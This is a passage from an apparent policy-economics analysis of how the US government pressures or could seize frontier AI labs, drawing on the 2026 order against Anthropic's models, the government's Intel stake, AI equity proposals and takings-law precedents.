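Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic was heading for its share sale with a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and asked whether that figure allowed for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. DW said the order could be a major setback for the sale. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Anthropic and the government would make up within 48 hours and then clash again six weeks later. He also feared that OpenAI would hesitate over its next release and that foreign customers would look for suppliers in their own countries.

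Anthropic kept to its plan and published a prospectus in October, so the June order did not shut it out of the market, whatever its effect on the price. Business Standard reported that Anthropic linked possible "material revenue losses" in the prospectus to the actions of February and March, but stressed harm to its reputation from measures like the June order.

Anthropic had no listed shares for an event study, so the nearest substitute is the 3.7% fall in the thinly traded pre-listing contract. On a valuation of $1 trillion, a fall of that size would be about $37 billion. The calculation that converted February's 14% fall into a 16% chance of seizure gives a chance of roughly 4% here.

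The smaller fall may mean that traders expected the June order to be brief. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of a return in the United States by July 1 at about 58–67%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If the price fell only a little because traders expected the government to back down, we can't infer from it how they would react if the government didn't.

The share prices of Anthropic's listed backers and suppliers would be even harder to interpret. The letter arrived after the American stock market had closed for the weekend. By the time trading resumed on Monday, Hegseth had posted that events proved him right to drop Anthropic, and the security executives had published their own letter, so Monday's prices could reflect all three events. The effect was also probably tiny. If, to use invented numbers, a listed company worth $2 trillion owned $100 billion of Anthropic,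 a 3.7% loss on that stake would lower the company's value by less than 0.2%. Shares like that often move by 1% or more in a day for unrelated reasons. An index of AI companies might show wider alarm, but it would also reflect everything else that happened to the industry that weekend.

Sales figures have the same problem. Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, but the 18 days of controls made up only a tenth of that period, and sales were growing fast. Changes in customers' contracts may cause a more lasting loss. Spencer Fane now advises companies to require their AI suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. Being able to switch easily after a government order would also make it easier for customers to move to a cheaper model.

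Amazon's role complicates the idea that investors protect a lab. It had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and gains on that stake made up more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter. Yet its researchers' report led to the order. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, and by some accounts it warned Anthropic before it warned the White House. But it also sells competing models. The argument for investment restraint depends on investors suffering as a group when a government coerces a lab, and a large shareholder with a rival business may lose much less than the others.

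### Why the order ended

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as daily and intense. He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither of his letters is known to mention investors, sales or the share sale. This is only moderate evidence against market pressure as a motive, because a secretary who had given way to it would be unlikely to say so in writing.

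The sequence in which the models returned is more informative. Fable 5 was the model the general public used, so an official worried about lost sales would have released it first. Lutnick instead began with Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, and only for American organizations that protect critical infrastructure. He seems to have worried more about depriving the country's defenders of a tool than about Anthropic's lost revenue.

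The security concessions explain the end of the order better than investors' losses do, though perhaps not because they made Fable 5 much safer. Anthropic reports that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the new classifier fixed only a minor weakness. The government gained a say in future releases and the right to bring the controls back. Commercial pressure probably helped end the order by giving Anthropic a reason to settle, since the company was about to raise money from the public and could hardly do so while its best product was offline.

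Political pressure may also have played a part. The four House members had asked for answers by June 26, the day Lutnick first eased the order, though he might have done so anyway. Allies were unhappy too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about depending on American technology. If foreign governments and companies start buying AI elsewhere, American labs and their investors lose money. Fear of that loss may have influenced officials, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Legion's lawsuit was only three days old on June 26, and no judge had ruled on any part of it.

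## Government shareholdings in Intel and the proposals for AI labs

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the US government about a tenth of its stock in return for grants it had already won, and its share price rose. By the summer of 2026 officials were discussing stakes in AI labs too. If investors welcome the state as a part-owner, fear of losing them will do little to stop a government from asking for a stake.

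### Grants for shares

The Biden administration promised Intel up to $11 billion in grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration froze the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links with China. When Tan came to the White House on August 11 to defend himself, Trump asked him for 10% of the company. "He walked in wanting to keep his job," Trump told reporters afterwards, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

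About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, made the offer. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers from a shareholder lawsuit reported by WIRED. According to Intel's notes, Shapiro told its finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences, and he advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board recorded that the terms were not attractive, then approved them two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

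Intel reported the terms to the securities regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The government would release $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act money and pay another $3.2 billion over time under Secure Enclave, a program to make secure chips for the military. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each. If some of the Secure Enclave money never arrives, the government still gets half of the shares set aside for that money, for free. The government gave up its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the profits it produced.

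The government has no board seat and must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could therefore cast about a tenth of the votes against shareholders who tried to undo the deal.

The government can also discourage Intel from selling off its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, without voting its shares. It holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%. At the late-November share price of $57.40, those warrants would be worth roughly $9 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

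US Steel gave the US government a golden share in return for approving its merger with the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. The owners keep the profits, much as Alibaba's owners did when a Chinese state fund took 1% of a subsidiary. Nippon Steel could have rejected these terms before investing, whereas Intel had already planned around its grants when the government changed their terms.

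### Why Intel's shares rose

Intel's shares fell 5% on the day Trump demanded Tan's resignation, although the market rose, Fortune (2025) reported. They gained 5.5% on August 22, the day of the deal, according to Wccftech's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan & President Trump*, but technology shares also rose that day. An event study limited to August 22 would miss much of the reaction, because investors had seen the deal coming. Intel's shares had risen about 25% that month, according to The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*.

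Intel's stock closed at $24.80, CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal* reported, so the government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion. Intel was exchanging them for $8.9 billion that it had already been awarded, though it might have failed to meet some of the conditions on that money.

Intel's share price could rise even if the deal was bad for shareholders, because the deal removed a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Intel is worth 100 with the government's goodwill and 80 without it. If traders think the two outcomes are equally likely, the company trades at 90. A deal that secures the goodwill but costs the owners 5 raises that to 95. The shares gain more than 5%, yet the owners are 5 poorer than if the government had never threatened them.

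Some of the gain may also reflect favors investors expected from the state. Aniket Shah of the investment bank Jefferies said investors thought these companies now had "a customer and a spokesperson in the government" (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*). Shares in smaller companies jumped after similar deals, but the gains did not always last. Shares in Trilogy Metals, a minerals explorer, rose from $2.09 to as much as $10.60 within days but had fallen to $3.62 by late August 2026.

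Private investors kept putting new money into Intel. The chip designer Nvidia bought $5 billion of its shares in a deal that closed in December 2025. In August 2026 Intel offered 210.5 million new shares at $95 each, about $20 billion in total, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The government's stake was worth about $61 billion when the share price peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion on November 6, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. The November value was still 2.75 times what the government paid.

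The swings in Intel's share price probably have more to do with the boom in AI chips than with the government's shareholding. Two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached record share prices in June and had fallen 60% and 55% by November, about as far as Intel.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government stakes can harm investment by drawing too much money to the chosen companies. Intel's market value rose by more than $180 billion between the government's investment and January 2026, then fell by almost $60 billion after poor results. Cato concludes that politics drove most of the rise and diverted money from better companies. The fall reversed only about a third of the rise, which is weak evidence that politics drove most of it, and the shares later went far higher. But Cato's general concern is reasonable, since Bloomberg found speculators trying to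 guess which company Trump would pick next.

The stake may not survive a legal challenge. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in a Delaware federal court in April 2026, arguing that the board gave in to extortion and that the CHIPS Act doesn't let the government demand stock in return for a grant. The Justice Department replies that the act expressly allows the arrangement. The court will hear the case on December 10. According to Rami and Griffin, a ruling for Paisner would cast doubt on the government's other stakes under the act, including those in IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

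### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that he expected to meet AI companies about a partnership in which "pieces could be given to the American public". He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, cites reports that the talks were about companies volunteering shares, and that the returns would pay for public purposes such as dividends to households. Sam Altman of OpenAI had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

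The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI's executives had later suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, puts that stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The plan could extend to 5% stakes in other developers and may need an act of Congress. In the latest reports, from early July, the talks were still at an early stage.

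Trump said he had spoken to all the companies, but a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has itself proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, so it does not oppose public ownership in principle, but it is not known to have offered any of its own shares.

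Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares, on businesses with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI models, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that already qualified would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and others would owe it when they grew large enough. The bill's official summary also describes rules to cover companies that move abroad on paper while Americans still run them. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

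Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list from Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares. They would use the votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. This might not give them much power at Anthropic, because the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the tax took only half of the ordinary shares, the commission would probably have at most about a quarter of the votes.

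Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. The bill would pay out 5% of the fund's value annually, or $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the dividend is also meant to support. Labs that reinvest their cash pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell large amounts of stock every year, competing with labs that were trying to sell new shares.

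### What the Sanders bill would do to investment

The tax would reduce the expected payoff of investing in a startup that hoped to become a large AI company. In the earlier illustration, an investor wants to end the year with at least $1.10 for every dollar put in. If the government is certain to take half the shares, the investor must expect the company to return $2.20. An investor who expects to triple the money would still have $1.50 after the tax and would invest. One who expects a gain of 30% would have 65 cents and would not invest. The second investor would stop funding the company once the chance of the tax applying rose above about 31%.

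New investors in companies that had already paid the tax would face it only if Congress repeated it. The time inconsistency problem is that Congress could promise to impose the tax only once, but the next Congress could tax the remaining half. Lenders would be safer than shareholders because the tax would take stock, not the lab's cash.

The bill's other main rule, which might do more damage, would require AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that an AI company could not lend to or own shares in a non-AI business, or have owners engaged in one. Read literally, this could force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic and cut Google's AI lab off from the company's search profits. Labs that depend on a rich parent or corporate investor would need to raise more money from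 other investors just after the government had taken half their stock.

The Center Square, a news service, quoted analysts who said the bill would drive AI companies overseas. The rules against moving offshore would make it difficult for existing companies to leave, but would not stop founders from starting new labs abroad.

### Sharing gains, sharing losses

Supporters of public stakes argue that the public helped create AI and should share the wealth. Sanders says AI companies built their products from the collective knowledge of humanity. He compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that those funds invest income from resources that governments already owned or controlled. The comparison would be closer if the government charged for something it supplied, such as land, power or research funding, instead of taking shares that investors had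 paid for.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government could use state-run AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and tie benefits to approved behavior. A 5% passive stake would give officials little new power to do any of this, since the Pentagon and the Commerce Department put Anthropic under heavy pressure without owning a share. A commission with half the votes would be a more serious worry.

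DeHaven's concern applies to small stakes too. The government buys from AI companies, regulates them, and can sue or prosecute them, so it can't be impartial if it owns part of one. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, it would profit when an order against Anthropic sent customers to OpenAI. Stakes in all the leading labs would reduce this conflict of interest, but smaller competitors would still be exposed to it.

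Investors in a lab might still welcome the state as a shareholder, because it would then lose money when it harmed them. How much this protects them depends on the size of the stake. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the government can seize a prize worth 10, gets a benefit of 2 a year from leaving the lab alone, and gets 1 a year after a seizure. The prize here is the value of the lab, so a government that already owns part of the lab gains less by seizing the rest. The last column assumes that a government order cuts the value of a $1 trillion lab by 3.7%, the fall in the price of Anthropic's pre-listing contract in June.

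| Government's stake | Lowest discount factor for holding back | Highest discount rate | Government's loss from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 12.5% | Nothing |
| 5% | 0.88 | 13.3% | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 0.88 | 14.3% | $3.7 billion |
| 50% | 0.75 | 33% | $18.5 billion |

A stake of 5% or 10% hardly changes the government's incentives. A 50% stake would change them a good deal, but investors would already have lost half the company to get that protection. The calculation may also overstate the effect, because the officials who decide on an order don't receive the profits from the government's shares.

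Despite the rise in its share price, Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt sales outside the United States, which made up 76% of its revenue, and could deter potential merger partners. The Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with future laws, and no other agency has promised to support it. An AI lab's foreign customers might object more strongly to a government stake, because the lab handles their data and can cut off their access.

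### A gift or a mild expropriation

Even if a company agrees to give up shares, the state may in effect be expropriating them, depending on what would have happened if the company had refused. Intel's board disliked the terms, and a government lawyer told the company that refusing would have consequences. I would call that a mild expropriation, though Intel received its money early and some relief from conditions in return.

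OpenAI's offer is harder to classify. Altman raised the idea more than a year before the government restricted Anthropic's models, so those restrictions can't have prompted it. But the company discussed the 5% figure while the Sanders bill, which would take 50%, was before Congress. Giving away 5% could be a sensible way to avoid that larger loss. If the bill had a one-in-ten chance of becoming law, it would cost shareholders an expected 5% of their holdings, so giving away 5% to remove the risk would leave them no worse off. But a gift to the president doesn't bind Congress, and a later administration could ask for more.

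### What restrained the administration

Intel's owners lost part of their company but kept control, and new investment continued, so the deal couldn't show whether officials would retreat if investment fell. If anything, it probably encouraged officials. On July 2, the day OpenAI's offer became public, Trump told CNBC that he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion" on Intel. Even at its June peak, the stake had gained only about $52 billion.

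Some of the terms suggest that officials cared about the market. The government could not sell its shares for a year and can now sell only through broad public offerings, which protects other investors from a sudden flood of stock. It also agreed to take no seat on Intel's board. These limits may reflect Intel's bargaining, or the government's interest in the value of its own shares, as much as any worry about future investors.

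A simpler explanation is that officials did not need to ask for more. They wanted Intel to keep making advanced chips in the United States, and the warrants make it expensive for the company to give up control of its factories. They could also influence AI labs without owning shares, as the June restrictions on Anthropic had shown.

The administration also had less to bargain with at the labs. It was holding back $8.9 billion that Intel wanted, while the leading labs had no comparable grants for it to release. It could threaten a lab's contracts or restrict its models, but a court might find it unlawful to demand stock in return for backing down, and the legal basis of even the Intel deal is still disputed. The AI plan might also need a vote in Congress. In public, Trump and Sacks talked about voters, shared wealth and political control, and neither gave fear of losing investment as the reason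 to go slowly.

### Taking over after investors leave

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan E. Sanders propose that the government act after investors have left, by rescuing OpenAI and Anthropic if they collapse. They argue that the market may decide neither company can ever earn a lasting profit, because a new model loses its value within months, the best models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. Even then, they say, many people would miss the products, and the companies' researchers would still be valuable to the country.

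Their plan would divide each lab in two. National laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress, and public utilities would run the data centers as they run water or power systems. The models could then be open to inspection and free of advertising. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers' pay would fall toward civil service levels.

Here the loss of private investment is the reason for a takeover, whereas the argument for restraint treats it as a deterrent. In the earlier model, a government has nothing more to lose by frightening investors who have already left. The lab would also be cheap, since the government would owe little for shares the market considered almost worthless. Wilson took over the railways in similar conditions, when they could no longer raise private capital on reasonable terms, though he guaranteed their owners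 an income.

If investors knew that the government would step in only after a collapse, the plan should not discourage them much, because shareholders would lose nearly everything anyway. Lenders would have more reason to worry, because they depend on selling chips and buildings when a borrower fails, and the essay doesn't explain whether they would be paid. The rule would also have to define failure clearly. A lab's valuation can halve without the company nearing collapse, and investors would be nervous if officials could decide whether that counted as failure.

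A hostile government could also help cause the failure by canceling contracts, blacklisting a lab or stopping it from selling its best model until investors left. It could then take over what remained for very little. Schneier and Sanders don't propose this, but their plan would reward it unless a court or another independent body decided whether the market had truly rejected the lab.

Paying for the labs might be the hardest part. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion are four times the $200 billion federal research portfolio that the essay cites, though they are spread over several years. The government would have to honor the contracts, renegotiate them or break them, and breaking them would pass losses to data center owners and their lenders. Lower pay could also drive researchers to Google or Meta, which can fund AI from their other businesses even if investors abandon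 the independent labs.

Investors have not rejected the labs so far. When the essay appeared in August 2026, Nvidia's shares were slumping and SpaceX's had fallen soon after the company listed. Chip shares fell sharply again in the autumn, but Anthropic still filed publicly in October to sell its shares.

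## What it would cost to seize a frontier AI lab

Seizing a thriving lab would cost far more than taking over a failed one after its investors have left. Anthropic is the easiest to price, because it published its accounts in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November.

### Anthropic's price

Before the sale, Anthropic's target valuation was about $1.4 trillion. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Extra shares that the banks then sold brought the total to $119.5 billion (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*,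 2026). Some of this went to co-founders selling their own shares. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the sale, so it may now hold close to $250 billion.

Anthropic's share price has swung widely since its IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day 17% above the offer price. Five days later they fell below the $83 offer price in early trading, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). On the morning of December 2 they traded at $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). A government paying the market price for the company would have owed about $500 billion more on December 2 than on November 24.

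The cost also depends on which shares the government would have to pay for. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share on the first day, which implies about 13 billion. The difference is probably stock that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold. If so, a court would have to decide whether the government owed them about $400 billion for it.

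Anthropic's commitments have grown too. Its amended filing of November 2 put them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $69.8 billion is due within a year, and nearly half of the total is due before the end of 2030 (AdValorem, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). A government that seized the company would take on these commitments along with its cash.

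### What the Constitution requires the government to pay

When the government takes private property, it normally owes the market value, what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay the part of a tugboat's price that the government's own wartime demand had added. If officials seized a lab because they thought its next model would win a war, the government would not owe extra for the model's value to the war effort.

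The government also can't lower the bill by threatening to take the property. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court said that compensation should ignore any fall in value caused by the planned taking. Suppose an export order cut Anthropic's price by 10% and a seizure followed a month later. The owners could ask for the earlier price, which would be about $150 billion higher, but they would have to show that the order was part of the plan to seize the company.

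If the government takes a business temporarily, it owes something closer to rent. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years to wash its personnel's clothes. Kimball had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government owed the company for this lost trade as well as for the use of the plant.

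In 1943 the US government took control of most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. One small operator, Pewee Coal, lost about $36,000 over five and a half months of federal control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay $2,241, the part of the loss caused by higher labor costs the government had imposed. Four of the nine justices thought that a government running a seized business should bear the business's losses generally.

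These rulings leave a very wide range of possible compensation for an AI lab. If investors want a 10% yearly return on a company worth $1.5 trillion, a year's use of it is worth about $150 billion, before counting any customers who leave. Under the 1918 railway formula, Anthropic's owners might get nothing, because the company made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026.

The government usually owes no compensation for regulation, even when it is severe. In 1942 a federal agency ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more essential work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners had no right to compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The June order against Anthropic's two models looks more like the gold mine order than the Army's use of the laundry.

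A regulation can still count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. The government must usually pay if a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land. But in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court remarked that owners of business property other than land should expect that new rules might make it worthless. That would probably make it harder for the owners of an AI lab to win compensation, since their most valuable property is software.

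If the government demanded a copy of a model, the closest precedent might be *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given regulators secret data about its pesticides, and the Environmental Protection Agency used some of it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that using the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a promise of secrecy, but not if the company could have known from the law at the time that the agency might use it. Labs that now give officials early access to their models should therefore get any promise of secrecy in writing.

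### Three prices for control

In the simplest seizure, the government buys every share. Buying only 51% would cost less and be enough to control a company with one class of stock. Porcaro points out that at Anthropic the government could take only the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share, which together control the company. The table applies the offer price and the December 2 price to about 18 billion shares. Nobody knows what the Class T and Class F shares would sell for, so the last two rows use invented percentages.

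| What the government takes | Cost at $83 a share | Cost at $112.71 a share | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion | Control and all the profits |
| 51% of the ordinary shares | $765 billion | $1.0 trillion | Half the profits, about a quarter of the votes |
| The two special shares, if control is worth 10% of the company | $150 billion | $200 billion | Control, no profits |
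| The two special shares, if control is worth 1% of the company | $15 billion | $20 billion | Control, no profits |

The 51% option would be a bad purchase, because the founders would still outvote the government, as they would under Sanders's bill.

Porcaro argues that the two special shares could be cheap to seize because they carry no right to profits. A court would set their price above zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but the price might be far below the value of the whole company. The compensation would go to the founders' holding company and the trust. Ordinary shareholders might have only a weak claim, partly because Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that the trust might act against their financial interests.

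An older case supports Porcaro's view. In 1918 the government requisitioned one manufacturer's entire steel plate production for the year. Omnia Commercial, which had a contract to buy some of it cheaply, lost the profit it expected. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the manufacturer's steel and not Omnia's contract. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would be in a similar position if the government took only the founders' and the trust's shares.

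The government could also cite market prices to argue that votes are worth little. Non-voting shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade only slightly below its voting shares, and the seven partners who bought non-voting Anthropic stock paid the same price as the public. The founders would reply that votes on ordinary shares are cheap because they don't affect any outcomes, while the Class F share carries control over almost everything.

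Other labs have the same weakness. A nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI appoints the company's whole board, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. Porcaro writes that the companies may have only themselves to blame, because they have spent years warning the public not to trust them to wield this power alone.

### Why the cheap route might fail

Congress would almost certainly have to authorize the seizure, given the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman in *Youngstown*. Courts, not Congress, would decide what compensation is just, but Congress could define the property it was taking. If it defined the property as two shares, a court might reject that definition and treat the seizure as a taking of the whole company.

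During the Second World War, the U.S. government took nearly all the stock of General Aniline & Film, a chemical and photographic company tied to Germany's IG Farben, and controlled the company for more than twenty years before selling it to the public in 1965. But it took the profits along with the votes, from owners it considered enemies. Taking only the votes of an American company would be new, and judges tend to be wary of novel ways around a constitutional protection.

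The founders also own ordinary stock. When the government takes part of someone's property, it generally owes compensation for damage to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders own 10% of a $1.5 trillion company and the seizure halves its share price. They would lose $75 billion on their ordinary shares and could try to claim that too. The government would answer that the holding company owned the Class F share and the founders own their ordinary stock separately, so that stock is not the rest of the property it took.

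The special shares might also lose their power once the government held them. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will run Anthropic through the Class F share until enough of them have left, when the trust will take over. If the founders resigned after a seizure, the Class F share might no longer carry a majority of the votes, and the government would then depend on the Class T share. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the government would gain little control through a board that the staff could help to remove.

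Porcaro expects ordinary shareholders to sue, and their best argument would be that the government had in effect taken the whole company. They could prove this more easily if officials shut the company down or gave its products away than if officials ran it much as before. A cautious administration could weaken the shareholders' case by changing little at first.

### What shareholders recovered after 2008

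During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took large stakes in the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders spent years in court and got very little back.

AIG was about to go bankrupt in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion at a high interest rate and required it to hand over almost 80% of its stock. The rescue eventually grew to about $182 billion, and the government made a profit of roughly $23 billion. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars.

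In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the stock. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his ruling against the Fed, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue.

The appeals court's reasoning would be a serious problem for Anthropic's shareholders. If the government took the two controlling shares and ran the company badly, most of the harm would reach shareholders only through the company. A court could then rule that only Anthropic had the right to sue, and the government would be choosing Anthropic's board.

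Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In September 2008 their regulator took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return the Treasury received senior preferred stock, which paid a 10% dividend before other shareholders could receive any, and the right to buy almost 80% of their ordinary shares for a token price. By 2012 the two companies had drawn about $187 billion from the Treasury.

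That August, as the companies were returning to profit, the regulator and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a requirement to hand over nearly everything they earned from 2013. Within a few years this "net worth sweep" had brought the Treasury at least $124 billion more than the old dividend would have. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers. An appeals court rejected claims for compensation in 2022, partly because buyers of the shares knew that the law let the regulator take control. In 2023 a jury found that the sweep broke an implied term of the shareholders' contract and awarded them $612 million, about half a percent of the extra $124 billion.

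Anthropic's owners would have a stronger case than AIG's did. Anthropic is not bankrupt and its shares have buyers every trading day, so no judge could say that its owners would have had nothing without the government. The mortgage companies are a more worrying comparison, because they were recovering in 2012 and the government still took their profits and kept almost all of the money.

Private investors soon returned to AIG, buying $8.7 billion of its shares in May 2011 and the last of the government's stake by the end of 2012. In 2009 regulators told ten large banks to raise about $75 billion of extra capital, and nine did so within months without new public money. Lenders kept buying Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's bonds because they trusted the government to back the companies. Many investors even bought both companies' ordinary shares, which at times traded below a dollar, betting that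 politicians would one day release the companies from federal control.

Rescue made investors in other companies feel safer, so the crisis doesn't show how they would react to the seizure of a healthy business. The sweep is a better test because no emergency required it. It didn't noticeably drive investors away from other financial companies, though by then they probably saw the two mortgage companies as a special case.

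### What Congress would have to vote

Buying all of Anthropic for $1.5 trillion would use most of the roughly $1.8 trillion that Congress approves in yearly spending bills, so the government would borrow the money instead. At 4%, interest would cost $60 billion a year, less than the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes for its commitments in the next twelve months.

An administration might not need to ask Congress for the purchase money first. Since 1956, a permanent fund has paid court judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress. If a law authorized the seizure but left the price to the courts, the owners would have to sue, and the fund would pay them with interest if they won. Starr's case against the government over AIG took more than six years. The price would therefore do little to deter a president who expected to leave office before the government had to pay.

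Running the lab is a separate cost. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. If revenue stopped growing but every customer stayed, the lab would fall about $37 billion a year short before paying its staff. If half the customers left after a seizure, the gap would be about $71 billion a year.

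Anthropic's cash could cover the larger gap for perhaps three years. The November share sale made the company easier to seize because it raised money that a government could then spend. Under Porcaro's plan, officials would control close to $250 billion while paying for only two shares. In the earlier model, the gain from a seizure rose by more than $100 billion in a week, while the yearly benefit of leaving the company alone hardly changed.

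Once the money ran out, Congress would have to find $70 billion or more every year for one lab, compared with about $25 billion for NASA. Anthropic also expects to need more computing than it has ordered so far. Congress often passes its spending bills late, so data center owners could not rely on receiving their rent on time. A disagreement over one such bill closed much of the government for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

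If the seizure frightened investors away from other labs, the government might have to replace their money too. Anthropic's share sale and SpaceX's in June together raised nearly $195 billion, about as much as the whole federal research budget. Only part of SpaceX's money is for AI, since it also builds rockets. But Congress has never paid for a civilian technology on this scale. The Apollo program cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over more than a decade.

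### What the government would be left holding

Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, and the share sale made many of them rich. Paying full price for all the shares could make it even harder to keep them, because they would get their money at once and have less reason to stay. Under Porcaro's plan they would keep their shares, whose value would depend on how well the government ran the company. They might stay to protect that value, or sell while they could.

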